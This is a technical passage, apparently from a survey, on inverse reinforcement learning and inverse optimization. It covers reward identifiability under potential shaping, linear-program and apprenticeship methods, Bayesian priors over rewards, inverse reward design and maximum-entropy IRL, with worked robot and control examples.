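Every policy's total changes by the same constant, (1−γ) times the expected φ of the starting state. This is *potential shaping*, with φ as the potential, up to a sign convention. Kamoutsi and colleagues derive it the same way from their description of the inverse-feasible set. The ambiguity therefore comes from the equality constraints and would appear in any linear program that has them.

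Shaped versions of the same reward can look different, as two rewards for the robot show. The *presence reward* gives the robot 1 for every step at the shelf. The *penalty reward* gives it −0.5 for waiting at the dock, −0.5 for driving away from the shelf, and 0 otherwise. Shaping the presence reward with φ(dock) = −1 and φ(shelf) = −2 produces the penalty reward.

| Policy | Non-zero occupancies | Total, presence reward | Total, penalty reward |
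|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the shelf and wait there | (dock, drive) 1/2, (shelf, wait) 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Wait at the dock | (dock, wait) 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Drive back and forth | (dock, drive) 2/3, (shelf, drive) 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

The totals differ by 1/2 in every row, so we cannot tell from an agent's behaviour in this warehouse which of the two rewards it has. This is true even if the agent makes mistakes, as long as it responds only to differences in the total.

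The two rewards favour different policies when the transitions change, because the shaping term contains the old transition probabilities. Suppose a new conveyor belt carries the robot to the shelf if it waits at the dock, and a blocked aisle keeps it at the dock if it tries to drive. The best policy under the presence reward is to wait. Under the penalty reward, waiting incurs a penalty of 0.5 and driving into the blocked aisle incurs none, so the best policy is to keep driving into it forever.

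A constant reward is pure shaping, with the same potential in every state, so adding a constant to a reward does not change which policies are optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. For the two-task agent, a similar requirement assumed that it disliked neither task. Here the requirement makes no such assumption, because the observer can add a constant to any reward until no entry is negative. But a constant reward also meets the requirement, so the trivial answer is not excluded.

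Kamoutsi and colleagues instead require the λ(s, a) to sum (or, for continuous spaces, integrate) to one, and prove that this excludes constant rewards. Shaping changes v but not λ, so the presence reward and the penalty reward either both meet the requirement or both fail it.

### Ng and Russell's program

Ng and Russell wanted a single reward function that was neither trivial nor needlessly complicated. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classes their method as an explicit case of inverse optimization. In the finite-state version, the reward r(s) depends only on the state, and the observer knows the transition probabilities and the agent's action in every state. Under a fixed policy, the state values v(s) solve a system of linear equations, so each value is a linear function of the unknown rewards.

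The margin in a state is the expected value of the next state after the observed action, minus the same quantity after the best alternative. The program is

maximize (the sum of the margins over all states) − κ·(the sum of |r(s)| over all states),

subject to every margin being at least zero and every |r(s)| being at most r_max. The first term favours wide margins, and the second is the usual 1-norm penalty for sparsity. The bound r_max stops the observer from increasing the margins without limit by scaling up the reward.

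For the robot, let the reward be x at the dock and y at the shelf. The values are v(shelf) = 2y and v(dock) = x + y, so the margin is y − x in both places, and every reward with y ≥ x fits the robot's behaviour. With r_max = 1, the program maximizes 2(y − x) − κ(|x| + |y|). The solution is x = −1 and y = 1 for any κ below 2, and x = y = 0 for any κ above 2.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) derive a formula for this critical value of κ and suggest using a value just below it to get the simplest nonzero reward. In the robot's case, this does not give the simpler reward x = 0, y = 1, which ties with the others only at exactly κ = 2.

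The answer x = −1, y = 1 is the presence reward doubled and lowered by one, so it would also send the robot to the conveyor belt. The margin and the penalty contribute little to this result. Because r depends only on the state, the penalty reward is ruled out and constants are the only shaping terms left. If the robot's true reward penalized idling at the dock and gave nothing for being at the shelf, the program would return the same wrong answer.

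If rewards can depend on actions, the ambiguity returns. The margins cannot resolve it, because shaping does not change how much worse an alternative is, so only the 1-norm distinguishes the rewards in the program. Written as lists of four numbers, the presence reward has a 1-norm of 2 and the penalty reward has a 1-norm of 1, so the penalty reward would score better than the presence reward.

### Inconsistent trajectories

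Zhu and colleagues rewrite Ng and Russell's program so that people without a background in optimization can solve it with CVXPY, a standard modelling language. They point out that most IRL methods search for a local optimum of a non-convex problem, so two runs may give different answers. This matters in fields such as neuroscience, where researchers may base later experiments on the rewards they infer from an animal's behaviour.

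In their first test, an agent moves around a grid of 16 by 16 squares, and 10% of its moves go in a random direction. The program took 1.65 seconds to recover a reward from the optimal policy. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, and the best action was the same under both rewards in 94% of squares.

An observer often has only a record of states and actions, and the recorded actions may be inconsistent. For example, an animal may run left for water and later run right for food from the same place. If the observer requires both actions to be optimal under one reward, the zero reward may be the only one that fits.

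Zhu and colleagues split the record into segments and fit a separate reward to each, requiring the actions to be optimal only among the states the agent visited in that segment. They drop transitions to other states and rescale the remaining probabilities. If an action leads only to states outside the segment, they treat it as staying in the current state.

They tested this on an agent that chases a single reward around a 48-by-48 grid. Each time the agent collects the reward, a new one appears elsewhere. The record had 2,022 actions, and the reward changed location 48 times. The method found every location correctly, in 0.43 seconds total, and predicted 94% of the actions.

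The test was easier than it sounds because the method received the times at which the reward moved. The agent reaches the reward at the end of each segment, so an observer who picked the last square of each segment should do as well. In practice, an observer has to find the breaks between segments first, and every extra break makes the behaviour easier to explain, so with enough segments an agent that wanders at random would appear to pursue a series of goals.

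### Apprenticeship learning as a min-max problem

Sometimes the observer only wants a policy that does at least as well as the one it has seen. In *apprenticeship learning*, which Abbeel and Ng introduced in 2004, the observer assumes that the true reward belongs to some known class and looks for a policy that is safe to use whichever member of the class is the true one:

choose a policy to minimize the largest value, over rewards r in the class, of (the observed policy's total − the new policy's total).

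The result is never above zero, because the observer could just copy the observed policy.

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, study this problem for a class that contains all weighted averages of k known rewards. For any policy, the worst case is then one of the k rewards themselves. If d_E is the observed occupancy measure, the problem becomes a linear program that Syed, Bowling and Schapire proposed in 2008:

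minimize ε, subject to (d_E − d)·r_i ≤ ε for each i, the flow constraints and d ≥ 0.

The unknowns in this program describe a policy, and those in its dual are a value for each state and a weight for each of the k rewards. If we swap the order of the minimum and the maximum, the new policy is chosen for fixed weights, so it is the optimal policy under those weights. Solving the dual therefore gives the weights that minimize the suboptimality loss, which is how far the observed policy falls short of the optimum.

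If the observed policy is optimal for some reward in the class, the smallest loss is zero. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that the optimal weights in the dual are then exactly those that make the observed policy optimal. Junca and Leiva extend the result to any convex class of costs, and point out that apprenticeship learning therefore picks an arbitrary member of the inverse-feasible set. Nothing in the problem favours one member over another, so the answer depends on the details of the solver. (They go on to propose a method that selects the member nearest to a prior guess.)

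Apprenticeship learning can imitate a policy perfectly even when its estimate of the reward is uninformative. In the robot example, let the two known rewards be 1 for each step at the shelf and 1 for each step at the dock, and let w be the weight on the first. Any w from 0.5 to 1 fits. At w = 0.5 the robot earns the same wherever it is, so we would learn nothing about its objective from a solver that returned this weight. The new policy would still be right, because to do as well as the observed policy on both rewards it has to spend half its discounted time at the shelf, and only the observed policy does that.

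Kamoutsi and colleagues show that if the observed policy is not optimal, the new policy is optimal under the weights from the dual. How much it improves on the original depends on the class. A driver whose route wastes both time and fuel does worse than necessary on every weighting of the two, so the new policy beats the driver on all of them. But if the robot drives back and forth, its policy is optimal under the weight w = 0.5, so the loss is zero and the new policy, like the robot, spends only a third of its discounted time at the shelf. The suboptimality loss also favours indifference in ordinary linear programs.

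This approach uses only the occupancy measure, so the observed policy can be random or depend on the agent's whole history. Ng and Russell's program instead requires the agent's action in each state.

### What the linear program needs

Many IRL methods, including maximum-entropy IRL, solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they update the reward. The linear programs above avoid this inner loop, but in their basic form they need the exact transition probabilities and a table with an entry for every state. The program for the 16-by-16 grid with five actions is small, with 1,280 occupancy variables and 256 flow constraints. A robot arm described by ten measurements, each rounded to one of ten levels, has ten billion states, and the program would need a flow constraint for each one.

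Kamoutsi and colleagues (2021) shrink the problem by describing occupancy measures and values as combinations of a fixed list of features, and they replace the known transition probabilities with a simulator that the observer can query. The number of samples required grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and does not depend on the size of the state space. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations and of the number of updates, down to a floor set by how well the features can represent the true occupancies and values.

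Kamoutsi and colleagues (2024) consider continuous states and actions, which produce infinitely many inequalities. They check the inequalities at randomly chosen points and bound the error that the unchecked ones can cause. The number of points required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the method suits only small and medium-sized problems. Small violations also matter more when the agent gives more weight to future rewards. If every inequality holds to within ε, the observed policy may be up to ε·(2−γ)/(1−γ) worse than the best one, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, this bound is 101·ε.

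An observer may have only a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without the transition probabilities or a simulator. For this case, *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the occupancies and transitions from the records and loosens the constraints to allow for errors. The rewards that satisfy these constraints still form a polyhedron. Under an assumption about how well the data cover the possible behaviour, the agent's policy is nearly optimal for every reward in this set. One part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories. Another depends only on their length, because the records stop after H steps while the agent's problem continues.

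In the experiments, with a discount factor of 0.95 and trajectories of 20 steps, this second part is at least 0.7, and no two policies can differ by more than 2, so the guarantee is weak at that length. In practice the method did better than guaranteed. On random problems with ten states and two actions, it generally came closer to the optimal behaviour than a maximum-likelihood method given the same number of trajectories.

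Kim and colleagues' set always contains the zero reward. To avoid selecting it, they choose the reward that maximizes the gap between the agent's policy and a deliberately poor one, such as picking actions at random. This gap is again a margin, but measured against one alternative instead of all of them.

Kim and colleagues also add human judgements to the program. If a person prefers one trajectory to another, a linear inequality requires the preferred trajectory to have the higher total reward. Such comparisons can rule out rewards that are consistent with the agent's behaviour. Suppose a person compares a robot that starts at the shelf and waits there with one that starts at the dock and drives over. With normal discounting and no rescaling, the presence reward gives them totals of 2 and 1, while the penalty reward gives both zero. A strict preference for the first therefore rules out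 the penalty reward. The robot's behaviour could not provide this evidence, because the robot does not choose where it starts.

### Exact recovery in linear control systems

Engineers often describe a machine by a list of numbers x, such as positions and speeds, that changes at each step according to

next x = A·x + B·u,

where u is the control input and A and B are fixed matrices. If the cost is quadratic in x and u, the best controller is a fixed matrix K, with u = K·x. As with other curved objectives, the agent's choice can then reveal much more than a corner would.

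In the simplest case, x is how far a room is from its target temperature, u is the heating or cooling, and next x = x + u. The agent minimizes the sum over time of q·x² + ρ·u². If it always halves x, then u = −0.5·x. When p·x² is the smallest achievable sum from state x onwards, the best controller is u = −p·x/(ρ + p), and matching this to the agent's behaviour gives p = ρ. The Bellman equation is then p = q + 0.25·ρ + 0.25·p, so q = ρ/2. The observer learns how the agent weighs discomfort against effort, but not the overall scale of q and ρ.

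Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, handle the general case with semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming in which some of the unknowns form matrices that must never assign a negative cost. They fix the cost of control and solve for the cost of the state. If the observer's estimates of the controller K and of the resulting motion are exact, every solution of their program reproduces the expert's controller exactly. The observer does not need to know A and B, because noise-free records of the system under sufficiently varied inputs give an equivalent program. For four state variables and one input, this takes at least 16 observed steps.

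Even then, only the controller is sure to be right. With four state variables and one input, the controller has four numbers, while the state cost has ten. Nguyen and Dao note that infinitely many costs fit whenever a system has fewer independent controls than state variables, as most machines do.

There may also be no cost of the assumed form that explains the observed behaviour. Nguyen and Dao give an example of a controller that keeps a system stable but is not optimal for any cost of the standard quadratic form. This can happen when the observer copies an expert's motion onto a slightly different machine. They therefore add a term to the cost that multiplies x by u, and prove that every stabilizing controller is then optimal for some cost. This is because the larger class includes costs that penalize the squared difference between u and K·x. Such a cost simply rewards following the controller,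 so finding one that fits is no evidence that the controller was optimizing anything else.

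## When a regularizer is a prior over values

Many objectives can fit the same behaviour, and observers often use a regularizer to choose among them. In some cases a regularizer is equivalent to a *prior*, the probability distribution an observer assigns to possible objectives before seeing any of the agent's decisions. In those cases, choosing a regularizer means assuming something about what the agent is likely to want.

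### From penalties to priors

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an objective θ after the observer has seen the data:

P(θ | data) = P(data | θ)·P(θ) / P(data).

P(θ) is the prior, P(data | θ) is the *likelihood*, and the result is the *posterior*. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives

−ln P(θ | data) = −ln P(data | θ) − ln P(θ) + a constant.

Data-driven inverse optimization minimizes a loss plus a penalty. If the total loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood and the prior is proportional to exp(−penalty), this sum equals the negative logarithm of the posterior up to a constant. The objective that minimizes it is then the most probable one given the data, called the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate.

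*Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017) lists the two standard cases. A squared norm corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and a 1-norm to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and thicker tails. *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors* (2017) explains that if the penalty is the squared distance from a guess, the Gaussian is centred on that guess, and a heavier penalty means a smaller variance. Penalizing squared distance from a nominal objective is therefore equivalent to using a Gaussian prior with that objective as its mean.

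Without a nominal objective, the Gaussian prior is centred on zero. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) stresses that this is a substantive assumption about every coefficient in a regression. When the coefficients are an agent's values, the prior treats an agent that wants nothing as the most probable kind.

Suppose an agent keeps a room at its preferred temperature θ, and the observer's thermometer has Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The observer's prior for θ is a Gaussian with a mean of 20 degrees and a variance of 1. After one reading of 23, the most probable value of θ is 21.5, halfway between the prior mean and the reading. After nine readings that average 23, it is 22.7.

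The usual data-driven formula instead adds κ·h(θ) to the *average* loss. If κ pulls the estimate from a single reading of 23 down to 21.5, it does the same with nine thousand readings that average 23. To represent a fixed prior, κ must shrink as 1/N, where N is the number of observations. Many observers choose κ by cross-validation instead, but *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors* points out that the prior then depends on the data, so it no longer represents what the observer believed beforehand.

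The correspondence is exact for the distance loss if the best decision is always unique and the noise in the records is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. The negative log-likelihood is then the sum of the squared distances divided by twice the noise variance, plus a constant.

### The missing term in the suboptimality loss

For the suboptimality loss, the correspondence is only loose. The natural probability model to compare it with is the Boltzmann model, in which an agent with reward r picks the decision x̂ with probability

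exp(β·r(x̂)) / (the sum of exp(β·r(x)) over all allowed decisions x).

A larger β means a more reliable agent. If L(x) is the suboptimality loss of x, the negative logarithm of this probability is

β·L(x̂) + ln(the sum of exp(−β·L(x)) over all allowed decisions x).

The first term is the suboptimality loss times β. The second, a normalizing term, makes the probabilities add up to one. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of decisions that are close to optimal, so it is near zero when one decision is much better than the rest and largest when the agent is indifferent between all of them. Because it depends on the objective, leaving it out can change which objective fits best.

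Its absence helps to explain why the suboptimality loss favours indifference. Suppose the two-task agent has to use whole units in situation A, which gives it 13 options, and the observer again has 90 records of (3, 1) and ten of (2, 1). The suboptimality loss is smallest at p = 0.5. But at p = 0.5 the options (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) are equally good, so the Boltzmann model gives (3, 1) a probability of at most one third, although the agent chose it 90% of the time. The values that maximize the full likelihood are p ≈ 0.675 and β ≈ 6.8, without any prior. (The normalizing term does less if the observer overestimates the agent's reliability. With β fixed at 30, the estimate of p falls to 0.55.)

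The extreme case is the zero objective, whose suboptimality loss is always zero. Under the Boltzmann model, it gives each of the 13 options a probability of 1/13, so it poorly explains an agent that nearly always makes the same choice.

The normalizing term also causes trouble in the paper that proposed Bayesian IRL. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(α·Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and α plays the role of β. The sum that normalizes these probabilities depends on the reward, but their formula for the posterior treats it as a constant. Taken literally, with a uniform prior over rewards between −R_max and R_max, the formula makes R_max in every state the most probable reward, because this gives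 every action its highest possible Q*, even though a constant reward explains nothing about the agent. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by dividing by the sum in each state.

Choi and Kim also interpret several earlier IRL methods as MAP estimates, allowing any score of how well a reward fits the behaviour to replace the log-likelihood. For Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories, the score is minus the suboptimality loss and the prior is uniform. Maximum margin planning, without its margin term, uses the same loss or its square with a Gaussian prior. Maximum-entropy IRL uses an actual log-likelihood with a uniform prior. Ramachandran and Amir similarly show that when the observer knows the agent's whole policy, Ng and Russell's 1-norm penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior.

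Treating a regularizer as a prior is useful because it makes each method's assumptions about rewards explicit. But the suboptimality loss is not a negative log-probability of the behaviour, so methods based on it do not find the most probable rewards under any stated model of how the agent acts.

### One objective or a whole distribution

A MAP estimate is a single objective, whereas the full posterior also shows how uncertain the observer should be. Suppose the two-task agent always chooses optimally. After situations A and B, every p between 0.5 and 2/3 explains its choices equally well, so the posterior is the prior restricted to this range. If the prior is uniform, no single value of p is most probable, but the observer can still calculate a 60% probability that p is below 0.6, and therefore that the agent will choose (0, 3) in situation C.

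That probability depends on what the prior is uniform over. We could also describe the agent by how many units of the second task it would give up for one unit of the first, a number between 1 and 2. A uniform prior over this number gives (0, 3) a probability of 50%, while a uniform prior over the direction of the weight vector gives 61%. An observer with no opinion about the agent's values still has to choose one of these priors.

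Ramachandran and Amir approximate the posterior by sampling. Their algorithm takes a random walk through possible reward functions and spends more time at the more probable ones. It recalculates the optimal policy only when a step changes which policy is best. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of the sampled rewards was much closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's method, and the resulting policy performed much better.

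They recommend the posterior mean over the MAP estimate, because a posterior often has several peaks and the highest may not be representative. They also prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss under the posterior. This holds because a policy's total reward is linear in the reward function, so its average over the posterior equals its total under the mean reward.

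Choi and Kim disagree, and give an example in which the posterior mean leads to the wrong policy. Five states form a chain, with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action usually moves the agent right, and the other returns it to the first state. The observer sees the agent try to move right in every state, knows the three middle rewards, and has to infer the other two. Even with a Gaussian prior centred on the true rewards, the optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses the return action in the first state, while the policy for the MAP estimate is correct.

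The two results are compatible, since a policy with the smallest expected loss can still be wrong in a particular case. The error here comes from the Boltzmann likelihood. The rewards that make a policy exactly optimal form a convex set, so their average also makes it optimal. But the Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, so it gives some probability to rewards outside this set, which can move the mean outside the set.

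Choi and Kim's larger experiments show how much the prior matters. An agent moved around a 24-by-24 grid, and the observer inferred the weights on up to 576 regions from ten 50-step trajectories. The table compares three methods for 576 regions. The true weights came from a Gaussian distribution, which the second method used as its prior.

| Method | Distance from the true weights | Loss from using the resulting policy |
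|---|---|---|
| MAP, uniform prior | 13.87 | 1.06 |
| MAP, true Gaussian prior | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| Maximum margin planning | 2.38 | 13.72 |

The true prior greatly improved the estimated weights and improved the policy. Maximum margin planning came just as close to the true weights but produced a far worse policy. A Gaussian prior keeps all the weights small, which can put an estimate near the true weights even if it reflects little about which regions the agent prefers.

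Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi recently applied the same approach to inverse optimization in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*. They consider only weight vectors of length one, which fixes the scale and excludes the zero objective. The prior is either uniform over directions or concentrated around a guess. At each step, their algorithm proposes a new direction near the current one, solves the forward problem under it in every situation, and accepts or rejects it based on the prior and how well it explains the records. The accepted directions give a *credible region*, which contains the true direction with, say, 95% posterior probability. In simulations, these regions contained the true direction about as often as they should, and shrank as the data grew.

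Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi also consider agents whose weights are slightly disturbed before each choice. For these agents, the algorithm first uses inverse optimization to find the disturbed weights behind each decision. When several weight vectors fit a decision, it picks one, so it only approximates the posterior. Observing decisions in more varied situations reduces this error.

They prove that the posterior concentrates on the true objective if the prior gives some probability to every region around it, and if every wrong objective leads to a different decision in some situations the observer will eventually encounter. Without the second condition, more data may not help, because if two objectives give all the observed behaviour the same probability, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities.

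The penalty an observer uses does not necessarily reveal what they believe. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) warns that the same estimate can be the posterior mean under one prior and the MAP estimate under another, and *Bayesian l0-regularized Least Squares* (2017) shows how to construct a penalty that reproduces a given posterior mean. A 1-norm penalty often sets weights to exactly zero, but only because the observer reports the most probable point. The corresponding Laplace prior gives zero probability to any weight being exactly zero.

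An observer may also add a regularizer for reasons unrelated to beliefs about the agent. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use one to guard against unrepresentative samples. An observer who wants to predict decisions in familiar situations can test the regularizer on decisions held back from the fitting. But the observer cannot use such a test to choose between two objectives that predict the same behaviour in all the available situations. In that case, the regularizer acts as a prior whatever the observer's reason for adding it, and the observer needs a reason other than test performance to trust it.

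### Regularized apprenticeship learning

Apprenticeship learning picks an arbitrary objective from those that fit. Junca and Leiva add a prior guess to avoid this. They minimize

α·‖c − ĉ‖² + (the expert's total cost under c − the lowest possible total cost under c),

where c lists the cost of each state-action pair, ĉ is the nominal cost vector, and every entry of c lies between −1 and 1. The expert is the agent whose behaviour the observer sees. The second term is the suboptimality loss, so the method works for experts who make mistakes, but ĉ is the centre of a Gaussian prior only in the loose sense above. They prove that the new policy is optimal for the cost vector that the method finds. A larger α gives the guess more influence compared with the expert's behaviour.

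Junca and Leiva suggest setting α to zero if the observer has no prior guess. But c = 0 is then always a solution, because no cost vector can have a lower suboptimality loss. The algorithm may therefore return a cost vector that depends on where it started and when it stopped.

Their first experiment concerns a shop that can stock up to 15 units of a product and faces random demand averaging 10 units per period. Three numbers determine the costs: the cost of ordering a unit, the cost of holding it and its sale price. The expert acts as if holding stock were much more expensive than it is, so it keeps too little. The nominal costs come from general knowledge of the business, because a guess based on the expert's behaviour would add no new information. With α = 0.1, the results were:

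| | Order cost | Holding cost | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Costs the expert acts on | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Nominal costs | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Estimated costs | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The learned policy matched the optimal one except at a few of the highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units. This is a large improvement on the expert, but the distance between the estimated and true costs fell only from 2.06 to 2.05. The order cost moved towards the truth, the sale price barely changed, and the holding cost moved away from the truth, towards the expert's mistaken value. Comparing the learned policy with one computed from the nominal costs alone would show how much the expert's behaviour contributed.

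The three estimated numbers also only summarize what the method infers, which is a separate cost for each of the 136 combinations of stock level and order. Junca and Leiva then find the order cost, holding cost and price that best fit those 136 costs.

In a second test, the expert was optimal, but the nominal costs contained random errors of up to 100%. The estimates got worse as these errors grew, so even optimal behaviour did not correct for them.

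A third test used the mistaken expert again and increased α from 0 to 0.5. The estimated costs moved closer to the true costs as α rose, and the learned policy did better than the expert throughout. However, the nominal costs in this test were the true costs. A larger α pulls the estimate towards the nominal costs whatever they are, so this result shows little about how the method would perform with imperfect nominal costs. Junca and Leiva describe the choice of α as an open problem.

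They also tested the method on a grid where obstacles cost 1, goals cost −1 and all other squares cost 0. They got the expert's policy by stopping a solver early. The nominal costs were correct for a random half of the obstacles and a random half of the goals, and zero everywhere else. As α rose, more of the estimated costs were near zero and the main obstacles stood out more clearly. When α was too large, the estimate could miss obstacles that were absent from the nominal costs.

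With α at 0.001 or 0.005, regularizing towards the nominal costs brought the estimated costs closer to the truth but made little difference to the learned policy. The nominal costs were an incomplete guess, but they never marked an empty square as an obstacle or an obstacle as a goal. An observer guessing at an agent's values could easily make such errors.

### How the reward is written down

A norm penalty depends on how the observer describes the reward, for example on the units. If the observer measures distance in metres instead of kilometres, the weight on distance becomes a thousand times smaller, and its squared-norm penalty becomes a million times smaller. The observer can then conclude that the agent cares about distance while incurring little penalty.

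The effect is harder to notice in sequential problems. Suppose an agent earns nothing for walking from a starting point to a place G, then earns a reward of 1 for leaving G, with no discounting. The agent takes this path whenever the alternative is worth less than 1 and refuses it whenever the alternative is worth more, so the observer knows that the two steps are worth 1 in total.

The behaviour does not show how to divide this total between the steps, because potential shaping can move reward from one to the other. Minimizing the squared norm divides it equally, since 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 while 0² + 1² = 1. The observer therefore infers a reward of 0.5 for going from the start to G and 0.5 for leaving G.

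Suppose someone builds a new route to G, and the observer has no reason to think that using it earns a reward. Reaching G is really worth 1, but only 0.5 under the inferred reward. An AI system acting on that reward would prefer an alternative worth 0.7 and lose 0.3. If the observer had modelled the same agent's original journey as nine steps to G and one step out of it, minimizing the squared norm would give each step a reward of 0.1, and G would seem to be worth only 0.1.

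A full posterior at least shows the uncertainty. If the two rewards have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and their total is known to be 1, the reward for leaving G has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The chance that it is above 0.7 is then 39%. The system might still choose the alternative, but it would have a reason to ask first.

Changing the representation can even reverse which reward is more probable under the prior. If the observer writes the warehouse robot's reward as one number per state-action pair, a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1 on each entry makes the penalty reward about twice as probable as the presence reward. If the observer restricts rewards to functions of the state, the penalty reward has probability zero. The robot's behaviour cannot change the odds in either case.

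### What could justify a prior over values

Simplicity is the most common justification. Ramachandran and Amir argue that most states have negligible rewards in many real problems, and suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior for such problems. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* similarly explains Ng and Russell's 1-norm penalty as a preference for rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. For planning problems with a few valuable goals, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that makes each reward likely to be either very low or very high. For adventure games, they propose a prior in which similar states tend to have related rewards because, for instance, a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure.

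These priors are reasonable if we know something about where the reward came from. A game designer probably gave points for only a few events. There is less reason to expect a person's values to be sparse, or to be sparse in the features the observer listed. Shaping can also turn a reward that is zero almost everywhere into an equivalent one that is zero nowhere, so sparsity depends partly on how we describe the reward. Simplicity priors also cannot separate an agent's goals from its way of planning.

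Another source of information is what somebody has said they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who writes a reward function for a robot. A robot that takes this function literally may do badly in situations the designer never considered. The paper proposes treating the written reward, or *proxy*, as evidence about the reward the designer intended.

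They assume that the designer tends to choose proxies that work well in the training environment:

P(proxy | intended reward) is proportional to exp(β·(the intended reward earned in training by a robot that follows the proxy)).

Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over intended rewards. The normalizing term sums over all the proxies the designer could have written, so the designer's choice is strong evidence only if other proxies would have produced worse behaviour in training.

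*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. The training map has dirt and grass but no lava, and the designer forgets that lava exists. A proxy reward with any weight on lava would produce the same behaviour on this map, so the proxy provides no evidence about lava, and the posterior for lava's true weight is the same as the prior. If the observer instead centred an ordinary Gaussian prior on the proxy, the estimate would stay close to the designer's arbitrary weight on lava, and the observer would be as confident in it as in the weight on grass.

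Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this posterior with cautious planning. The robot sampled possible intended rewards and chose the route that did best under the least favourable ones. Maximizing the average reward would not have worked as well, because it ignores how uncertain the reward is. On test maps that were 5% lava, their robot entered lava less often than one that treated the proxy as the true reward.

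The approach also helped when two sensors agreed in training but gave conflicting readings on the test map. The proxy was based on one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in training, so the robot went to a target that both sensors detected. The robot performed worse when it first had to classify the terrain from raw observations and sometimes mistook lava for the target.

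A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that the designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. Inverse reward design still needs a prior over the intended rewards, as does a follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method cannot work well unless the prior gives some probability to a reward close to the true one. If the robot represented terrain by its colour values, for example, probably no linear reward would capture what the designer wanted.

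What developers know about how they trained an AI system could support a prior over its objectives in a similar way. They know what reward they used, and objectives that lead to poorly rewarded behaviour are less likely to survive training. But training does not distinguish between objectives that lead to the same behaviour in the training environment, just as the proxy did not show what the designer thought of lava. The prior should therefore be narrow where training would have corrected the system and wide where it would not. A squared distance from the training reward gives a prior with the same width in every direction, which implies confidence that nothing in training supports.

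## Inverse optimization and standard inverse reinforcement learning compared

Most IRL algorithms do not use the linear programs described earlier. Many assume that the agent acts partly at random, and find the reward that makes the observed behaviour most probable. The standard method of this kind is maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It minimizes a smoothed version of the suboptimality loss, but can give a very different answer from minimizing the suboptimality loss itself.

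### Maximum-entropy IRL

The observer chooses some features, such as the distance and duration of a driver's route, and computes their averages over the demonstrations. Many probability distributions over routes have the same averages. As *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, maximum-entropy IRL picks the one with the highest entropy. This is the most spread-out distribution with the right averages, so it builds in as little else as possible. If φ(x) lists the features of option x, the problem is

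maximize −(the sum over x of P(x)·ln P(x)), subject to the sum over x of P(x)·φ(x) = the observed averages,

with probabilities that add up to one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) writes out the Lagrangian, which has one multiplier θ_k for each feature. Setting its derivative to zero shows that P(x) is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x)). This is the Boltzmann model, and the multipliers are the weights in the reward, multiplied by β. So here too, the observer reads the objective off the prices of constraints.

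The same weights maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is the observed feature averages minus the predicted ones, so fitting raises the weight on features whose observed average is higher than the model predicts. Bärmann and colleagues' online update has the same form but uses the single best decision in place of the predicted average.

When transitions are random, the agent controls its actions but not their outcomes. The usual model is then an agent that maximizes its expected discounted reward plus α times the entropy of its action choice at each step, where α plays the role of 1/β. Skalse and Abate (2024) suggest in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is a plausible model of people who know they make mistakes. For example, a traveller may choose a direct train over a slightly faster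 route with several connections, because missing one connection would lose more time than the faster route saves.

*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) describes fitting a reward to demonstrations as two nested problems. The inner problem finds the agent's policy under a candidate reward, and the outer problem adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations more likely. This is inverse optimization with an entropy term in the forward problem.

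### The suboptimality loss as a limit

For a Boltzmann agent, the negative log-likelihood of an observed choice x̂ is β times its suboptimality loss plus the normalizing term. If L(x) is the suboptimality loss of x, dividing by β gives

L(x̂) + (1/β)·ln(the sum over x of exp(−β·L(x))).

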